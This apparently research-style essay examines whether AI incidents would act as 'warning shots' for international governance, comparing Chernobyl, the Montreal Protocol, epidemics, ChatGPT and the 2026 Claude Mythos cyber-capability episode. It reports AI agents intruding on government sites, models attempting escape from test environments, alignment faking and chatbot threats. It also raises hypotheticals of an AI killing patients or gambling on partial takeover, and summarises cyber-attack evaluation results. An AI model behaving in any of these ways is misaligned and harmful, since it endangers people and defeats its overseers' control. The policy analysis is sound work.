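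Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its Halley Bay station in the southern spring was about a third lower than in the 1960s. Like the Swedish ground stations, a NASA satellite had collected the evidence before anybody recognised it. The satellite had recorded similarly low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

The hole was alarming, but it did not confirm the 1974 theory. Molina and Rowland had led people to expect a gradual loss, mainly high in the ozone layer. The hole was sudden, seasonal and much lower, where there are too few free oxygen atoms for the cycle described above to work quickly. Some scientists suspected that changes in air circulation had caused it, and others blamed the sun's activity. Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested in 1986 that reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles were turning chlorine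 into a form that destroys ozone quickly. An expedition that year found unusual chlorine compounds over Antarctica, which supported their explanation but did not prove it.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They knew that CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere and that chlorine destroys ozone in the laboratory, and models predicted serious ozone losses if CFC production kept growing. But they did not know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and nobody had yet shown convincingly that ozone was thinning worldwide. Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole reported that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was highest. A large scientific review in March 1988 then attributed the hole mainly to CFCs and found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too.

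Accounts of the Montreal Protocol negotiations differ on how much the Antarctic ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates set it aside because they could not explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin thought it still changed the mood of the talks by making a large, unexpected loss of ozone seem possible. Litfin's account seems more plausible to the extent that delegates followed news coverage of the hole, but the official case for the treaty rested on atmospheric models.

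DuPont, the American chemical company and world's largest CFC maker, changed its position in between. It had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked less likely. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but they would cost more and few customers would buy them unless rules forced the change. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which American rules alone would not. DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs in early March 1988 and agreed to do so only after the scientific review came out later that month. The story people sometimes tell, that DuPont invented a profitable replacement and then changed sides, is therefore too simple.

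President Reagan's administration was hostile to most regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz and others persuaded it to support a strong agreement. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, gave developing countries ten more years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It also required members to review the controls regularly as the science changed. In 1990 members replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every country has since joined, and use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 98% from its 1990 level.

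The ozone case weakens the condition that the cause must be clear, because governments acted on a well-supported suspicion and made the treaty easy to tighten. Chernobyl weakens it too. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that the Soviet leadership knew by July 1986 that the reactor's design was partly to blame. The Soviet account to the IAEA that August still mainly blamed the operators. Governments adopted the treaties anyway, because a duty to warn neighbours does not depend on why a reactor exploded.

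### Three epidemics

SARS, a respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. It killed nearly 800 people and spread to more than two dozen countries before health authorities contained it in July 2003. The Chinese government had at first concealed the extent of the outbreak. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had asked in 1995 for a revision of the International Health Regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out, but progress was slow until SARS. They adopted the revised rules in 2005. Countries must now tell the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them.

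The comparison of crises correctly lists SARS as a case that produced no new binding treaty, but this understates the result because the revised regulations are binding. Their reporting duty is in some ways broader than the nuclear one because it can apply before a disease has crossed a border.

Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. The WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Reviewers criticised the delay, and the WHO reorganised its emergency work, but no binding agreement followed. The WHO already existed and the virus was known, but most of the harm fell on three poor countries with little power to make others negotiate.

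COVID-19 harmed every country, but governments took far longer to reach an agreement than they had after Chernobyl. They agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, nearly five and a half years after the first known cases. The United States had pulled out of the negotiations that January. The agreement gives the WHO no power to enforce it. Members left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex, and they could not open the agreement for signature until they had adopted that annex.

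Disputes over where the virus came from made all this harder. Some people blamed infected animals and others a laboratory in Wuhan, and the argument became part of the rivalry between the United States and China. This uncertainty was more damaging than the uncertainty over the ozone hole, because the negotiators in Montreal had a specific gas to restrict even though they did not know how the hole formed. With COVID-19, whether governments should regulate wildlife markets and farms or laboratory research depended on where the virus came from.

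The hardest negotiations were between richer and poorer countries, over who would get vaccines and on what terms. During the pandemic, wealthy governments had bought up early supplies, while COVAX, a scheme for distributing vaccines fairly, fell short of its goals. Agreeing on the virus's origins would not have ended that conflict, so disagreement about them probably was not the main reason for the delay.

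### How AI did on the five conditions in 2026

AI's international institutions are poorly prepared to draft an agreement after a shock. The IAEA was 28 years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and no international body for AI has comparable expertise and experience in drafting treaties. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, and a network of government institutes tests AI models. These bodies could help draft an agreement, but they have never had to do so in an emergency.

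The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes it as part of a dialogue that would also exchange methods of testing advanced models. This is the closest AI equivalent so far to the 1986 notification treaty, although governments still had to settle the details in mid-November, according to Veja. The channel covers only two countries, so as described, it would give Australia no warning if an American company's agents entered another Australian government site.

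The Australian case also shows that harm across borders has begun, but on a small scale. Intruding on a website does not poison anybody's food, and most people abroad had no reason to feel affected. A partial grade therefore seems fair. Those who expect larger incidents would say that the grade will soon improve, though that would require more serious harm.

Attribution was more successful than many people expected, at least in the cases that became public. Press reports could name OpenAI as the source. It is harder to establish why its agents acted as they did, since a flaw in training, a badly built test environment and a careless instruction can all contribute. Chernobyl and the ozone hole suggest that countries could agree on a notification treaty without knowing the cause. A treaty restricting how companies train their models would need at least a well-supported theory of the cause,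 and the companies hold much of the evidence.

The grade for political alignment is the most disputed. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while President Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to the EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had just tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology and that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

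On that evidence, a treaty limiting AI development would have failed in 2026. The case for a warning system is better. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the 1986 treaties while they had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other. Each gave up very little by promising to report a radioactive cloud that the other would probably detect anyway. A promise to report AI accidents would mean giving up more, because AI developers' secrets are more valuable and their accidents are easier to hide.

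Whether a remedy is available depends on which problem governments want to solve. They could adapt the nuclear rules on notification fairly quickly, if they could agree on which AI incidents to report. A verified halt is much further off, and Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means for one because those means do not yet exist. AI also has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A frontier developer can support limits that also bind its competitors, as Amodei has done, but it has no safer product of equal ability to sell instead.

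## Alarm caused by what an AI system can do

Most of the shocks described so far hurt somebody. The ozone hole, however, frightened people before anyone could name a person it had harmed, and some people expect AI to cause similar alarm. They think an AI system would do something few had thought possible, and governments would infer from it what the next one might do.

A capability shock has the great advantage of having no victims, and it may come earlier than a disaster. But nobody can testify to Congress about a dead child or an oiled beach, so people have to infer the danger from a demonstration.

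Unlike a reactor meltdown, a demonstration of alarming AI capabilities also advertises the product, because it usually shows that the model can do valuable things too. Investors and governments may want more of the technology, as Americans wanted more rockets after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

The developer of an AI system usually decides when to disclose a new capability and how much to reveal. Massengill could not control when the public learned that its elixir was deadly, because doctors in Tulsa had seen patients die after taking it.

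### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had about 100 million users two months later. OpenAI had offered similar models to programmers since 2020, but now anyone with a browser could ask for a poem or a piece of code and judge the result. Politicians and the public learned what the technology could do at about the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

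Investors reacted to ChatGPT before most critics did. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. In March, eight days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything stronger. Thousands of people signed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because GPT-4, the letter and the statement followed ChatGPT so closely, it's hard to say how much of what governments did next was due to ChatGPT alone.

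The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on an AI system's purpose, such as screening job applicants. Such rules fit general-purpose models badly because people can use these models for almost anything. The European Parliament added duties for their makers in June 2023, and the law negotiators agreed on in December requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

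ChatGPT was only part of the reason the EU regulated general-purpose AI. The member states' governments adopted a position that covered it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, so they must have drafted it earlier. ChatGPT probably made the rules stronger and harder to drop, much as the elixir deaths did with the American drug bill. But the European rules were slower to take effect. Enforcement against general-purpose AI companies was not due to start until August 2026, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

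Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but the summit also commissioned an international scientific report. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and several other countries followed.

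None of this led to a binding international agreement to limit such models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, did open a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. But work on it had begun before ChatGPT was released, and it mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

President Joe Biden also issued an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institutes outlasted the order. The American one was renamed, and the British one mattered a great deal in 2026.

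### Claude Mythos Preview

Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that a draft blog post about an unannounced Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, had been in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that selected customers were already testing the model, which it called "a step change".

The formal announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

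Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were supposed to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers got a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and set a price for use beyond that.

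Anthropic discovered the problem, publicized it and supplied the remedy. It also argued that the discovery showed why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in people believing that its newest one is extraordinarily powerful, though that doesn't make the claims false.

Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The company published technical details of flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing useful about the document's contents. Once a flaw has been repaired, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had written the document by April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even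 real.

The best independent evidence came within about a week from Britain's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

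The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a different simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

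These simulated networks had nobody defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests did not check Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws in real software, but they did confirm that the model was unusually good at this kind of work, the claim governments most needed to check.

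By 1 June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026) was describing fears that Mythos would enable attacks as apparently overstated. The later test results point the other way. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three. A few quiet months would not settle the matter, because they could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or that restricting the model had worked.

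### What governments did about Mythos

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement to warn them about the new AI. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

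Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington the following week expecting to discuss war in the Middle East and government debt, but many wanted to talk about Mythos instead, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Most European regulators had not been able to test Mythos, and some complained that they had too little information. A European banker who had not tried it either said, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious."

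The British government was better placed because it had its own test results. Two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), cited them on 15 April in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. But they mostly asked companies to take precautions that companies should already have been taking, such as updating software and keeping backups.

The alarm seemed for a while to be shifting the administration's position on AI regulation. In its framework of 20 March, the administration had opposed most such regulation. On 6 May, Hassett told reporters that the White House was studying an order under which models that create vulnerabilities would be released to the public only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The president was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing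 at the last minute, amid objections from technology executives and some of his own advisers.

Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names neither Anthropic nor Mythos, but there is good evidence of a link. Two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, write in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order "has its roots in" Mythos. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, David Sacks, the presidential adviser who helped to narrow the order, gave Mythos as his example of the models it should cover.

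The order directed agencies to strengthen the government's own cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. It also directed them to design secret tests of how dangerous a model's cyber capabilities are. A model above a threshold that the agencies choose becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

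The proposal had become much weaker than Hassett's comparison with medicines implied. Drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938, but AI developers' participation under the 2026 order is voluntary, and one clause specifies that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Most large American developers had already agreed to let the government test their models before release. CSIS concludes that concern about Mythos changed the administration's overall approach very little.

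Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration took a much more drastic step when the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off all access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version already on public sale (Rinehart, 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime".

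Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, attribute the shutdown to a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models. If they are right, the shutdown was a reaction to a particular weakness as well as to the model's general ability. They also argue that officials who have prepared no moderate measures will have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing; in June 2026 the administration came close to trying both.

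Anthropic had been about to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the shutdown cut off the agency too. European officials, who had wanted rules for dangerous models, then asked Washington to let them use one.

### Seeing it and being told about it

Millions of people could see what ChatGPT did, but nothing it did looked very dangerous. Its ability to write passable poetry was frightening only to people who had thought about where the technology might lead. The danger from Mythos was much plainer, at least to anyone who believed the description of what it could do. But only about 50 organisations had the model at first, and everyone else had to rely on accounts from Anthropic, its partners and one British government laboratory.

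The public will probably learn about the most alarming capabilities second-hand. A company can't let people try a tool for breaking into computers without also giving it to criminals, and releasing a model that could help design a pathogen would be worse. Someone trustworthy therefore has to confirm that these capabilities are real. Britain had a body to do this in 2026 because it had used the attention that followed ChatGPT to build one, which may be the most useful result of that earlier shock.

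The American government took 11 months to issue an executive order after ChatGPT and eight weeks to issue one after Mythos. Second-hand alarm about Mythos may have led to faster action because cybersecurity already had agencies and budgets, and banks were worried about it. Another possible reason is that officials had been thinking about AI for more than three years by then. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the Mythos order required less of developers than the earlier one.

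### A capability that nobody announces

OpenAI could not have released ChatGPT without revealing what the chatbot could do, but Anthropic could have kept Mythos secret, at least for a time. The leak and the customers already testing Mythos made secrecy difficult. If Anthropic had used the model only internally, there would have been no customers, the AI Security Institute would have had nothing to test, and Bessent would have had no reason to meet the bankers.

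Executive Order 14409 does little about this. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order doesn't require this. The 30 days of access come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, so a company that doesn't share it with anyone never has to provide that access.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this "governance by streetlight", in which officials address only what they happen to learn about and miss what developers conceal. They imagine a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model. Its executives might hesitate to tell anyone after seeing how the government responded to Mythos.

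Competition provides some protection against a developer keeping a dangerous capability secret, because rivals tend to reach similar capabilities within months. OpenAI announced a restricted cybersecurity model nine days after Anthropic did. If three companies have the same dangerous capability and each has an independent 0.5 chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. But their decisions aren't independent, since all three saw the government shut down Anthropic's best models for 18 days. If they all make the same choice, the chance falls to 0.5.

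## Whether an event is taken as a warning

After a company discloses a dangerous capability, or an AI system does harm that everybody can see, people still have to decide what the event means. This is *W* in the chain, and sceptics of warning shots attack it more than any other link. Most of them accept that alarming events may happen but doubt that enough people will draw the right conclusion.

### Eight criteria and two disasters

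Most of the eight criteria in the 2026 LessWrong framework concern interpretation. To work as a warning shot, an event should be:

- **Likely:** it is plausible, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it comes before the chance of an effective preventive response has gone.
- **Visceral:** it makes an impression.
- **Sudden:** it happens, or people feel its effects, over a short enough period for society to experience "a moment".
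- **Unexpected:** it differs from what the audience predicted, preferably by a lot, so that they can't dismiss it as bad luck.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **A cause of backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- **Met by an available response:** a worked-out policy already has well-placed advocates.

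The framework uses three grades: pass, uncertain and fail. It leaves the last criterion ungraded because that depends on preparation more than on the event. For two of its cases, the reasoning comes to this:

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | Plausible, but society might be too busy coping to act in time | Plausible, though defenders with early access to AI may prevent the worst |
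| Visceral | Strong | Pass |
| Sudden | Strong | Uncertain, because people may get used to attacks |
| Unexpected | Strong | Weak, unless the damage or AI's part in it is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Backlash | Weak | Weak, unless the disruption becomes intolerable |

The main weakness of a pandemic as a warning about AI is that its cause may be hard to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might look like a natural one. The company whose model helped the attacker could search its records, but it may not have kept them. An attacker could also split the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that no company monitors. Even if investigators traced the pathogen to AI, doctors would probably be using AI to fight it, and many people would want more of the technology.

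A cyberattack would be easier to trace. When intruders broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how fast they changed their code was a clear sign of AI. But such attacks don't always attract public attention. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession took much notice. In 2021, criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, to ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped operations and drivers rushed to buy petrol. This attack disrupted more people's daily lives than the Ukrainian one, though it was less sophisticated.

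The most likely reaction to an AI-assisted cyberattack is a demand for AI-assisted defence. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 after disclosing that attackers had used its model Claude for most of the work in a hacking campaign. The American response to Mythos also fits this prediction, since the June order strengthened cyber defences and left testing voluntary. Whether the warning failed depends on the goal. The framework's backlash criterion suits people who want to halt AI development, but someone who wanted better-protected power stations would count the same event as a successful warning.

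The framework is based on reasoning about what should persuade people, not on a comparison of past disasters. The ozone hole is an awkward case for it because, if Litfin was right that the hole changed the mood of the Montreal talks, an event can help without doing well on every criterion.

### Evidence and the people who read it

Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. People laughed because Sydney could not carry out its threats. Gwern compares this to laughing at a small child who threatens to kill you. We find the child funny because we know that nearly all children grow up into reasonably moral adults, but we have no such assurance about AI. Microsoft treated Sydney's behaviour as a bug to patch, and within about eighteen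 months people were setting its outbursts to music.

Any near miss can lead one person to conclude that disaster was close and another that the danger was exaggerated because nothing happened. Gwern thinks people in industry, who have reasons to carry on, usually draw the second conclusion. Investigators of a plane crash or factory explosion often find that workers had learned to live with a series of earlier faults, a process called the normalization of deviance.

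Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show where the disagreement lies. Let *D* be the claim that AI poses a much larger danger, and *X* the event that people have just seen. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid X)}{P(\text{not }D\mid X)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(X\mid D)}{P(X\mid \text{not }D)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the event is if the danger is real than if it is not. A legislator who gives the danger a 5% chance starts with odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks a real danger would make the event eight times as probable, her odds rise to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If she thinks a harmless chatbot would make threats just as often as a dangerous one, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 5%.

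In these terms, Gwern complains that people choose the ratio after seeing the event, and that many have an interest in choosing 1. This problem is serious but avoidable. The regulator tightened the rules after Three Mile Island even though the nuclear industry interpreted the accident favourably. People could also say beforehand what would change their minds. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends deciding how to respond before anyone knows whom the event will embarrass, to guard against panic and motivated reasoning.

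Holly Elmore's examples suggest that experts can disagree about whether an event is a warning even when they had agreed beforehand what would count as one. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she recalls that before ChatGPT, people in AI safety agreed that an AI caught pretending to share its developers' aims would be a reason to shut everything down. An Anthropic experiment later found a model doing something similar. Experts then argued about whether this was the red line they had imagined, and the researchers criticised journalists for misleading reports. Elmore says much the same happened with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. As AI systems passed successive versions, specialists argued over whether each was the proper test.

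She concludes that an effective warning has to satisfy three conditions. People must already know that the information it provides would confirm that AI is dangerous, they must recognise that information quickly, and the warning must point to a next step. As a counterexample, she imagines an AI in charge of intensive-care machines that decides to let several thousand patients die, at many hospitals and by different means. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and the remaining debate may turn to end-of-life care.

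An event can meet Elmore's conditions and still be unexpected, because people can think it improbable and still know what it would mean. One reader replied that an event that fits too neatly into what people already believe won't surprise them enough to teach them anything. But Elmore says ChatGPT surprised her because she knew the linguistic arguments for why a machine shouldn't be able to talk like that.

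The ozone hole supports her view, since scientists already had a theory that chlorine destroys ozone when the British measurements appeared. People needed much less preparation to see the elixir deaths of 1937 as a warning, because everybody already knew that medicine should not kill patients, and the law that followed was meant to prevent the same kind of harm. An AI incident serves as a warning shot only if it persuades people of a harm that is larger than the incident and often different in kind, so its effect depends more on what they already believed.

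People's prior beliefs will also differ. *Warning Shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, doubts that the public can still take in a warning as it once did, since political groups now get such different accounts of the world. If so, the same incident could greatly change the views of one party's voters and leave the other's unchanged.

### When the next incident is old news

In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that one of its chatbots was conscious. Most experts rejected the claim, and Google fired him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, coined the term "Lemoine effect" for a pattern in which early alarms are easy to dismiss and the subject is no longer news by the time better evidence arrives.

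*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, applies this to escape attempts. Around 2010, people argued that the world would surely pay attention if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape confinement. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". People could dismiss the attempts because they were rare, the tests were contrived, and the model was perhaps only playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a slightly more determined attempt next year won't seem new, and that a more competent one after that will seem even more familiar. A companion page, *The Lemoine Effect*, concludes that governments should act on ordinary warnings, because an unmistakable one may never come.

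Armed robots have followed a similar course, according to the LessWrong framework, with each step looking like a small change from the one before. Police used drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the press treated robot assaults as defence-industry news.

The opposing view is that many small events may persuade people when a single one does not. Suppose the legislator who starts at 5% sees eight incidents, each only 1.5 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds are multiplied by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and her estimate rises to about 57%. But this works only if each incident provides new evidence. If all eight come from one known flaw, she should count them roughly as one, which takes her to about 7%. Habituation is partly sensible, because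 an event that everybody expected is weak evidence, but it is a mistake to forget how much the evidence adds up to.

For that reason, it helps if somebody counts the incidents. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on a report about losing control of AI, the interviewer quotes Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly". Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly, who wrote the report, propose a framework for tracking warning signs and reporting them to policymakers before it's too late. This would not make a ninth incident more striking, but it would let an official see that there had been eight others.

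Baumgartner and Jones's work on sudden policy change gives another reason to doubt the Lemoine effect. Pressure can build for years before policy changes, so a long period without a response does not show that incidents are having no effect. But we would also see no response during those years if policy were never going to change.

Events in the year after Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, in August 2025, count against the strongest version of their claim. An attack by OpenAI's agents helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down, although AI systems had been trying to escape from test environments for some time. The attack had real victims, which made it recognisably worse. But Amodei had been thinking about such risks for years, so his reaction is better evidence of how executives respond than of how voters would.

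### Weak systems and wrong lessons

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fully capable rogue AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop in time, so any disaster humanity survives will come from a much weaker system. People may then learn to fear the wrong thing. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people and that the world needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

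*Preparing for a Warning Shot* disputes the first half of this argument. Current systems are uneven, so a model might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it can get away with it. Such a model could overestimate itself and fail in public. Developers also replace models often. A model that expected its successor to have different goals might gamble on a partial takeover now, because waiting would gain it nothing. Both points suggest that a failed takeover is possible across a wider range of ability than Kokotajlo thought. The essay claims only moderate confidence, and does not say that a high-profile warning shot is likely. One reader later commented that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be just the kind of event the essay had described.

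People may still learn the wrong lesson. When a system with uneven abilities fails, they can say that the next version will fix the weakness. But the lesson depends on the kind of failure as well as the strength of the system. People would learn mainly about misuse from a pathogen made with AI, and about loss of control from a model that deliberately evades its developer's controls, even if it does so badly.

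Specialists may not know what lesson to draw either. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. The engineers changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can't do the equivalent. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. People can then choose whichever explanation they prefer.

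Soares based his own pessimism partly on COVID-19. In 2022, he argued that if governments couldn't ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed millions, they would not manage the much harder task of restraining AI. Such research can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. The online supplement argues that few scientists do the riskiest work, that its benefits have been negligible, and that even a small chance that a laboratory had caused the pandemic should have been enough to stop it. Yet by August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and politics had possibly made the problem harder to solve.

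The comparison is informative because a ban on gain-of-function research looked inexpensive, whereas AI has far more money behind it. But the cause of COVID-19 was disputed, and the LessWrong framework also rates the pandemic as weak on that criterion. People who believed the virus came from an animal market had little reason to treat it as a lesson about laboratories. An AI accident with a clear cause would be a fairer test. According to the supplement, the American government seemed inclined by 2025 to stop funding gain-of-function research, so the failure was only partial, though five years would be a long delay in AI. Governments also eventually reached a pandemic agreement.

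Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample themselves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. Politicians could likewise use a minor accident with a weak AI to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The invasion is an unattractive precedent for good policy, but it shows that a mistaken or incomplete lesson can still lead to a strong response if people in power have prepared one.

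### What forecasters thought a warning would mean

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, examined how particular warning shots would affect estimates of AI risk. It surveyed 11 experts worried about AI and eight superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. Participants estimated the chance that AI would help cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The experts' average was about 17% and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. Participants then gave a new estimate, assuming that a specified event had happened.

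Three of the events were labeled "warning shot". The multiplier in the table is the average factor by which estimated extinction risk changes if the event happens, so 2 would mean the risk doubles.

| Event | Superforecasters (8 answers each) | Experts (5 answers each) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 16% likely; multiplier 13.4 | 37% likely; multiplier 1.9 |
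| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively | 32% likely; multiplier 3.2 | 66% likely; multiplier 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 38% likely; multiplier 2.4 | 54% likely; multiplier 1.4 |

The average multiplier of 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven had an average multiplier of about 1. Three of them would not have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. The experts' average for this event was also raised by one person, who would have tripled their own estimate.

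A later exercise with seven of the superforecasters shows how much the method of averaging matters. They considered combinations of four alarming developments, including the first and third events in the table. The group's estimate of extinction risk was 10.7 times higher if all four happened, a smaller multiplier than the earlier one for the first event alone. This time, the researchers averaged the forecasts before calculating the change, which gave less weight to one person's enormous ratio. Two participants had also raised their baseline estimates of extinction risk since the earlier exercise.

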